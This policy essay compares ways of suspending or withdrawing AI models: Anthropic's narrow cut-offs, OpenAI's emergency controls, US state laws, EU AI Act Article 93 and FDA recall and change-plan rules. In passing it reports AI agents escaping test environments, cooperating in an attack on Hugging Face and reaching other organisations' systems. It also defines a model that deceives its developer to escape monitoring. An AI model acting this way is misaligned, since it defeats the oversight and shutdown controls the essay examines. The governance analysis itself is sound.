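Anthropic compares its preferred safeguard to a circuit breaker, which shuts off one faulty circuit without cutting power to the rest of the house. Monitoring systems would detect a problem and respond where it occurs, for example by stopping one agent, closing one customer's account or shutting down one deployment (the model running in a particular setting). Anthropic argues that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations.

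The argument for narrow cut-offs is strongest when the model is behaving as designed and one user is abusing it. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, closing his account cuts him off without affecting anyone else. Mistakenly closing one account does little damage and is easy to reverse, so a company can act on a suspicion or let software act automatically. A measure that would also shut down hospitals' and banks' systems needs better evidence, which takes time to gather, so a narrow cut-off can often come sooner.

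A narrow cut-off works less well when the fault is in the model. Every agent that runs on the same weights may have the same tendency, so stopping one leaves the others free to repeat its behaviour. At Hugging Face, a circuit breaker would have had to recognise a large group of cooperating agents and stop all of them. A narrow cut-off does not suit the Amazon finding about Fable 5 either, since any customer who learned the technique could have used it, and Anthropic's remedy was to retrain a classifier for everyone. A sensible rule would start with the narrow measure and widen it when the same behaviour appears in a second, unconnected place.

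Press reports differed on whether Anthropic also opposed requiring developers to build a full shutdown mechanism. A Reuters report of 28 October, published by CNA, said the company "opposes requirements" for developers to build kill switches. Rozen's updated version, *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, dropped that claim and reported a warning that such a requirement could give officials a false sense of security.

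The updated version is much closer to Anthropic's position. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants all the leading developers to be able to turn their models off quickly, and Infobae adds that this includes models used internally. Anthropic objects to a law that deals only with shutdown. Cimino likewise wanted federal law to leave states a role in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model, which suggests that the company does not oppose all such rules.

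### OpenAI's letter and California's recommendations

OpenAI also supports outside review and emergency controls, but it did not propose letting a government block a model. The two companies had disagreed about this since at least June, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's plan.

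OpenAI's letter is more specific about how to stop a system. OpenAI avoids the term "kill switch" because no single button would work for every system. Depending on the problem, somebody might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI would require developers to build these controls and to use them when a threat appears. It would divide the duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls. It also warns that a developer cannot always disable copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

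California's experts reported on 18 November, and went further than either company.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 20 October | California's recommendations, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Evaluators with inside access check the company's risk reports | A yearly audit of compliance, and separate technical reviews when serious risks appear | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
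| Shutdown by the company | Every leading company should be able to do it quickly | Companies must build emergency controls and use them | Developers of large systems must demonstrate that they can do it |
| Power of the state | The attorney general may ask a court to suspend a model | No power to block a model | State officials may order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |

According to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state's power would apply only when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it. This condition leaves the first response to the people who understand the model. The condition doesn't help much if the developer insists that it has contained the danger and officials disagree. Somebody then has to judge the technical evidence, so the prompt court hearing Anthropic wants would be useful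 even if it came after the shutdown.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also recommends a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. This would restrict a kind of research, whichever model did it. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. They were due back in Sacramento on 7 December.

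### What the states already require

The laws states have already passed deal almost entirely with routine oversight. Under California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack. Newsom's experts would cut the 15 days to 48 hours.

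The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Analysts for the California State Assembly called the law's approach "very light-touch". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model whose developer has filed its reports properly.

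Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of large developers. Massachusetts may go further. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the state Senate that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Officials can learn from an audit that a company is breaking its own safety rules, but they need a separate power to act on the finding. California has begun to create a profession of such auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors.

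New York came closest to a general ban on dangerous releases. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that would replace much of it with text closer to SB 53 and remove the prohibition. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, kept the duties to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

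Under the deleted rule, a developer would have had to judge in advance what was "unreasonable" and risk a penalty if the attorney general later disagreed. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court would rule on a specific danger from a specific model, based on an evaluator's evidence. That would give companies more certainty, but it would also allow every release to go ahead until somebody finds a problem and wins a case.

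Eight states are seeking a court order without a new law. They are suing OpenAI and, as thezvi reports, have asked for an injunction against any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. This request is much broader than anything in Anthropic's letter because it covers a whole activity and has no harm threshold. It could also stop the tests that would show whether the new safeguards work. A court might reasonably bar tests with internet access and allow those on isolated machines.

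### Whether companies would tell evaluators the truth

The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would depend heavily on the people they evaluate. Access to a model would not show them which of a thousand test results worried the engineers, or which tests nobody ran because the answer might have been awkward. The engineers could explain this, but they would be explaining it to somebody whose report could lead a court to suspend their work. Few would lie outright. It would be easier to write less down, send questions to the lawyers, or answer only what the evaluator asked.

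Evaluators also have an incentive not to trigger a suspension, because doing so might make it harder to get another contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation organisation METR, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they get more work. The state-run fund in Anthropic's letter would reduce this pressure, especially if the state also assigned the evaluators. Anthropic's federal draft would have let companies pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay did not depend on the results. That safeguard is weak because a company could still choose a different evaluator the next year.

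American aviation separates the two functions. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and barely missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and can ground aircraft, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

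NASA removes names from reports before it shares what it has learned. The FAA has promised not to use the reports as evidence against the people who send them, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA issues alerts about the hazards it finds in them. This is good evidence that people report more freely to an organisation that cannot punish them, but weaker evidence that the system prevents crashes, because aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and cannot show how often a problem occurs.

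The system was also not designed to make manufacturers tell the truth. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, which was involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. An accurate account might have led the FAA to require expensive simulator training. An AI company under evaluation is more like Boeing than like a tired pilot who has misread a chart, because it knows far more than the regulator and could lose a lot of money.

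Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A description of an unusual failure might be enough to identify the company. Individual engineers could still report near misses to a body that has no part in suspensions and that conceals their identities, even if it could not conceal their employers'. California has no such body. The California Legislature's *SB 53* keeps incident reports from the public, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to other state agencies, so this confidentiality does little to reassure a company worried about the attorney general.

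Separating technical review from compliance audit, as OpenAI proposes, could make engineers more candid with evaluators, though OpenAI did not suggest it for this purpose. Technical reviewers need frank answers about how a model behaves, while an auditor can often check from documents whether the company followed its rules. If only the auditor could start a case, engineers would have less to fear from the reviewer. But there would have to be an exception for imminent danger, such as a model about to help somebody make a biological weapon, and those are the cases in which Anthropic wants evaluators to go to the attorney general. Engineers would therefore still have reason to hold back about the worst findings, but not about the ordinary faults that make up most of an evaluator's work.

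Trust alone will not ensure that companies disclose their worst findings, so the law has to penalize concealment. Anthropic's June framework is better on this than the published descriptions of its California letter. It treats missing reports or inadequate access as grounds for action in themselves, so a company cannot avoid a ban merely by withholding information from the evaluator. It would also prohibit misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. The weak point is the option that bars the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. If only the evaluator's finding of danger can support a case, a company needs to mislead only the evaluator. Letting the government test models itself, which Anthropic also supports in the long run, would give the agency a second source of evidence.

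### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who called the June order baffling, has argued that models are the wrong thing to regulate. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They proposed special rules for the few companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, just as regulators supervise a large bank as an institution as well as approving its products.

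They object to model-based rules mainly because the usual trigger, the amount of computation used in training, is a poor guide to danger. Developers can make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to the original model's training computation. A small company might also exceed a computing threshold without having the money or staff to comply with heavy regulation. And many risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models' weights and what it lets unreleased models do internally.

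Events in 2026 supported much of this argument. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the way OpenAI had isolated its tests was partly at fault. OpenAI's reported plan to reuse the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason to look beyond single products. Anthropic's framework already borrows from the company-based approach, since it covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

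A well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. Its managers may follow every procedure and learn after release that the model can do something nobody tested for. The public then needs that model to stop doing it. A sanction against the company would be too broad, because the company may sell several models and only one may be at fault, and too slow, because fines and new management take months to change what a model does. A model can also leave its developer's control if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and the company's good conduct then no longer protects anyone. Restricting the model therefore suits rare emergencies better than supervising the company, which suits routine oversight.

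### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Anthropic would be subject to these rules, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would presumably pay more for the company if a cabinet secretary could not halt its main product with a letter. The federal draft's high threshold, requirement of a judge's order and limits on other agencies would all have made such a halt less likely. thezvi accuses the company of putting its business interests first.

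The preference for narrow cut-offs is also convenient for Anthropic. It runs its models on servers it controls or rents, so it can disable one agent and keep charging its other customers. A publisher of open-weight models usually cannot disable downloaded copies. If customer-level cut-offs became the legal norm, Anthropic could comply easily, but some of its cheaper competitors could not.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using regulation to hold back competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would benefit everyone. The June framework exempts small developers, so the claim that Anthropic is holding back competitors is less convincing for start-ups than for large open-weight rivals.

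Anthropic's position has also moved towards stronger powers over its own products. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that enforcement before any harm had occurred, even in the narrowed form that remained in California's SB 1047, was "still a vector for overreach". Newsom vetoed that bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and The Decoder notes that no other major AI company publicly endorsed it before it passed. Anthropic's proposal would now let a court stop a model before anyone is hurt, including one that the company uses only internally. Commercial interest does not easily explain the inclusion of internal models, since a suspension could delay Anthropic's research while its competitors carried on. The threshold and the evaluator's pay deserve more suspicion. Anthropic has said it is reconsidering the threshold, and it has already offered California a stricter rule on the evaluator's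 pay.

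## The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has the kind of legal power that Anthropic proposed to California and that Congress has been debating. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office and does not need a judge's prior approval. By early December, it had not publicly used the power on any model.

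### Routine duties and the Code of Practice

Most of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, concern routine oversight. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every provider, which the Act defines as a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

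A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU on a large scale, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the European Commission can designate others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires providers of these models to reduce any systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay.

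A company can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it must prove compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

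The AI Office therefore both receives evidence from routine correction and handles restrictions. Engineers, like Anthropic's evaluators, have a reason to hold back their worst findings. The Act relies on fines for misleading answers to counter this.

### One model, from a first conversation to a fine

Suppose a Canadian company sells a model to European businesses through an API, and researchers in Estonia find that it gives unusually capable help with attacks on water utilities. The table shows what the Commission could do.

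| Stage | Evidence the Commission needs | Does the model stay on sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | None | Yes |
| Information request (Article 91) | No evidence of danger, but the request must state its legal basis and purpose | Yes |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The experts have reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | Yes |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The company's answers were insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Yes |
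| Structured dialogue (Articles 92 and 93) | None; the AI Office may hold one before it asks for access or for a measure | Yes |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | A systemic risk that the company offers to reduce | Yes, with the promised changes |
| Requested measure (Article 93) | For mitigation, serious concern after an evaluation; for restriction, withdrawal or recall, only that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Yes after mitigation; partly or not at all after the other measures |
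| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, such as ignoring a requested measure | Yes, unless the company withdraws it |

The Commission can skip several of these stages, but its AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini lawyers writing on WSGR Data Advisor. If the Canadian company responds by adding a classifier that blocks the attack requests, the case may end there as a routine correction.

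If the company's answers are vague, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through APIs and to source code. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

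The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and must consider any contracts they had with the company over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one. This removes much of the pressure on evaluators to please the company. That pressure was a weakness of Anthropic's federal draft.

Once the evaluation confirms the danger, the company might offer to keep its classifier in place and repeat the tests after each retraining. The Commission can make such commitments binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a finding that they broke the rules. Anthropic's dispute with Commerce ended in a similar agreement, but without a published procedure.

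Binding commitments could nevertheless make later corrections harder. If the company has promised to use a particular classifier, its engineers may need the Commission's consent to replace it with a better one. A promise to keep the rate of successful attacks below a stated limit would leave them free to improve the safeguard.

If the company refuses to do anything, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text applies the 3% limit to those breaches too. He puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company could still pay the fine and keep selling the model if it thinks the model is worth more.

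### The test for withdrawal

Withdrawing a model should require stronger evidence than repairing it, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023. The wording of the European Commission's *Article 93* suggests the opposite. The Commission may request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Only the article's opening words, "where necessary and appropriate", limit the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall.

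Commentators tend to add a condition of severity that the article does not contain. Christoph describes withdrawal as a step for "the most extreme case", and the Wilson Sonsini lawyers write that the Commission may request it "in serious cases". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is closer to the text when it describes intervention against models with systemic risk as being at the Commission's discretion.

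The broad wording may have a practical purpose. If a foreign provider refused to document its model or to appoint the EU representative that Article 54 requires, the Commission might want the model off the market whether or not it was dangerous. A test based on systemic risk would make that harder.

When the Commission wants a model withdrawn because it is dangerous, it should still have to meet the test for mitigation. Withdrawal is hardly "necessary" if a filter would solve the problem, and EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal as for mitigation, but no court has yet ruled on the point.

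The article also has a gap in its milder powers. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause omits Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to tell a company to carry out the tests that Article 55 requires. It could instead fine the company, or evaluate the model and request mitigation if the results were serious enough. It could also use the withdrawal clause, but withdrawal is far too severe a response to a missing test.

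The Commission "requests" these measures rather than ordering them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the stricter rules for AI systems, under which a national authority "shall take" measures, including a ban, withdrawal and recall, against a system whose operator has failed to correct it in time. With a model, the Commission may choose to do nothing, and the company may refuse a request at the risk of a fine. For a large company with many European customers, though, such a request differs little from an order.

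### Protections for the company and urgent bans

A provider has much better legal protection than Anthropic had in June. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it has the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. In urgent cases, they can impose the measure first and hear the company afterwards.

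The procedure for a fine is more formal. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must also give the company access to its evidence, although only the company's outside lawyers and experts may see confidential documents in full. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company that wants to keep selling its model during the case must ask the Court for a temporary suspension.

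The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can order them only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds that the company appears to have broken the law. If somebody had already used the Canadian model against a water utility, the Commission could use this power to stop sales while it investigated.

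The interim power depends on an apparent breach, so it does not cover a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. The procedural rules also set no expiry date for an interim ban, whereas Anthropic's framework would set one. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim bans, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators never granted.

### The Commission's record since August

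Before August, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI did so for a new model, and that a spokesman said the Commission would obtain access to Anthropic's Mythos, "if needed", once its powers began.

The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late for the first letters. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluation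 and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

In October, the inquiry turned to the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude models' access to three other organisations. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts met on 9 October to discuss the incidents.

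Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is weak, because the Act's duties arise when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI did not put anything on the market when its agents broke out of a test.

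The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the attack began the same day. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could not easily claim it was still in research. The other model, which is unreleased, is a harder case, as it would be under the Kill Switch Act.

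Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies. Even if the Commission proves a breach, withdrawal would be a poor remedy, because the danger arose in the companies' test environments. Asking the companies to isolate those environments properly would address the danger more directly and leave customers with a working product.

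The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission would also have to consider Washington's reaction. President Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies over a fine on Google, and he would probably object more strongly to a ban on an American company's main model.

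### Models hosted abroad and downloaded copies

The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If the Canadian company runs its model on servers in Montreal, it could comply with a withdrawal by turning away European customers, and would probably still be allowed to serve everyone else. That would protect Europeans from harms such as bad advice, but it would do little for the water utilities, because an attacker in another country could still use the model against them and one in Europe could disguise their location.

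Mitigation could protect the utilities better than withdrawal. A company that retrains a hosted model or adds a classifier will often make the change for all its customers, because keeping a separate European version costs money. The threat of losing European sales may therefore achieve more than withdrawal, if the company would rather fix the model than leave the market.

If the company ignored the Commission, authorities might turn to third parties. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that in certain circumstances they can ask internet services or others to restrict access to the APIs through which people use AI systems. Such restrictions would stop most ordinary businesses from using the model, but probably not a determined attacker.

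An open-weight model is harder to withdraw because neither a withdrawal nor a recall would reach the copies that other people already hold. The Commission could still ask the developer to take down its download page, even if the model is free, because the Act's definition of supply includes free supply in the course of commercial activity.

A request under Article 93 is also addressed to a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, generally when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If a Spanish software firm downloaded the weights and lightly fine-tuned them, a request to the original developer would not bind the firm. National authorities could still act against the firm's product under the rules for AI systems, but they would have to find each product first,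 and a criminal who ran the model on a private machine would not be selling a product they could act against.

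## Medical AI in the United States, where retraining is approved in advance

If a company promises the European Commission that it will use a particular classifier, its engineers may need permission to install a better one. American medical-device law can avoid this problem by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a list of future changes when it approves a device for sale. The manufacturer may then retrain its AI and release the new version without applying again, provided that version passes tests the FDA agreed to beforehand.

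### The three parts of a change plan

A device manufacturer can make minor changes without applying to the FDA and keep a record of them. It normally has to apply and wait for a decision before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every few months with new data, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device.

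According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on new scans or accepting images from another brand of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results the new version must achieve.
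- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version, because a device could become much worse over ten updates if each update only had to be nearly as good as the last. When a version fails its tests because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. A manufacturer that departs from the plan is generally selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to block.

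FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, is the current edition and keeps the three parts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to the plan itself still need a new application. New quality rules for device manufacturers, based on an international standard, took effect in February 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so more guidance may follow.

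Change plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 had a plan. More than half of these were in radiology.

### Retraining an X-ray reader

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The agency uses letters in place of percentages, so suppose the original version catches 85% of misplaced tubes and passes 90% of well-placed ones.

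The plan allows retraining on images from new hospitals if the new version catches a larger share of misplaced tubes and the share of well-placed tubes it passes falls by at most five percentage points. Because testing on a limited number of patients leaves some uncertainty, the low end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result) must also be above 85% for both measures.

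The company retrains the model on images from three new hospitals and tests it on 1,000 X-rays from other hospitals, 200 of which show a misplaced tube. The model catches 184 of those 200 (92%, with a range of about 87% to 95%) and passes 712 of the other 800 (89%, with a range of about 87% to 91%). The company can release this version without a new application.

If the model had caught only 172 misplaced tubes, or 86%, it would have looked slightly better than the original. But the range would have started just above 80%, so the company could not have been confident of any improvement, and hospitals would have kept the old version.

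A change outside the plan needs a new authorisation even if it works well. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer also trains the software to spot a collapsed lung, and it does this as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. The manufacturer still needs a new authorisation because the plan covered only feeding tubes. A planned change can also need one if the manufacturer alters the method. If the protocol required three radiologists to agree on the correct answer for each test image and the manufacturer used only one, it would probably have to apply again.

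Suppose the company releases the successful version and finds two months later that it skips images from one brand of portable X-ray machine. Images from those machines that show misplaced tubes stay at the back of the queue. The company restores the earlier version at every hospital. This is likely a recall under American device law, even though no hospital has sent anything back.

### Correcting a device and removing it

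FDA regulations use "recall" more broadly than the EU AI Act does. A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. The company can repair, modify or relabel the device where it is (a correction) or take it somewhere else (a removal). Improving a device that already complies with the law is an enhancement, not a recall. The same software update can be either, depending on whether the old version was unlawful.

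The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes according to the danger.

| Class | Danger from the faulty device | A possible fault in the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | It marks tubes in the lung as safe, and nurses start feeding before a radiologist looks |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | It skips some images, and a radiologist reads them later than he should |
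| III | Harm is unlikely | It displays the wrong version number |

A recall's class does not determine its remedy, so a company may resolve even a Class I recall with a patch. In the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues (2023), by contrast, more serious dangers lead to more drastic measures. The FDA's approach seems sensible for software, because a dangerous fault may have an easy fix.

Companies carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily, but they must tell the FDA within ten working days if they are correcting or removing a device to reduce a risk to health. The agency can order a recall only if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. It then gives the company the chance to have a hearing before deciding whether to require a recall. This resembles the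 provisional measure in Anthropic's framework, except that the agency, not a judge, makes the final decision.

The FDA ends a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the affected devices. The Kill Switch Act has no comparable test for ending an emergency order.

### Recalls of AI devices so far

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls.

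Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 involved delays or loss of function. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's authorisation, about double the rate earlier research found for devices authorised through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices use this route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to test it prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues suggest that the process may miss early failures. They recommend prospective testing, or authorisations that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

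Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper's conclusion presents the association without that caution.

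Public companies made 53% of the devices in the JAMA Health Forum study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors pressure these companies to launch quickly. Another possibility is that public companies sell more copies of each device, so more hospitals are likely to notice a fault.

The study is also less informative about AI than its title suggests. Twenty-seven of the recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which software alone would seldom cause. Lee and colleagues relied on public reports of validation and had little follow-up for devices authorised after 2022. They also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so they would have missed a fix to a bad model if the company called it an enhancement.

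Recalls can also last for years. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. A clear test for ending a recall does not ensure that the company finishes the work, although some hospitals may have repaired their devices long before the FDA closed the case.

Neither study establishes whether approving retraining in advance makes devices safer. Few devices had a plan by 2024, and Lee and colleagues did not compare devices with and without one.

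### A lung-scan tool updated under its plan

The best published example of a change plan in use is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. The first version used only CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version adds another neural network and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Because lung capacity is not available for every patient, the manufacturer, IMVARIA, kept the first version as a fallback.

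They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan allowed the new version to be at most ten percentage points worse.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

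The update passed easily, since even the low end of each interval was far above −10. But both intervals included zero, so the test did not show that version 2 was better. For patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. The plan let IMVARIA release a safe update without requiring it to fix this, the tool's main weakness.

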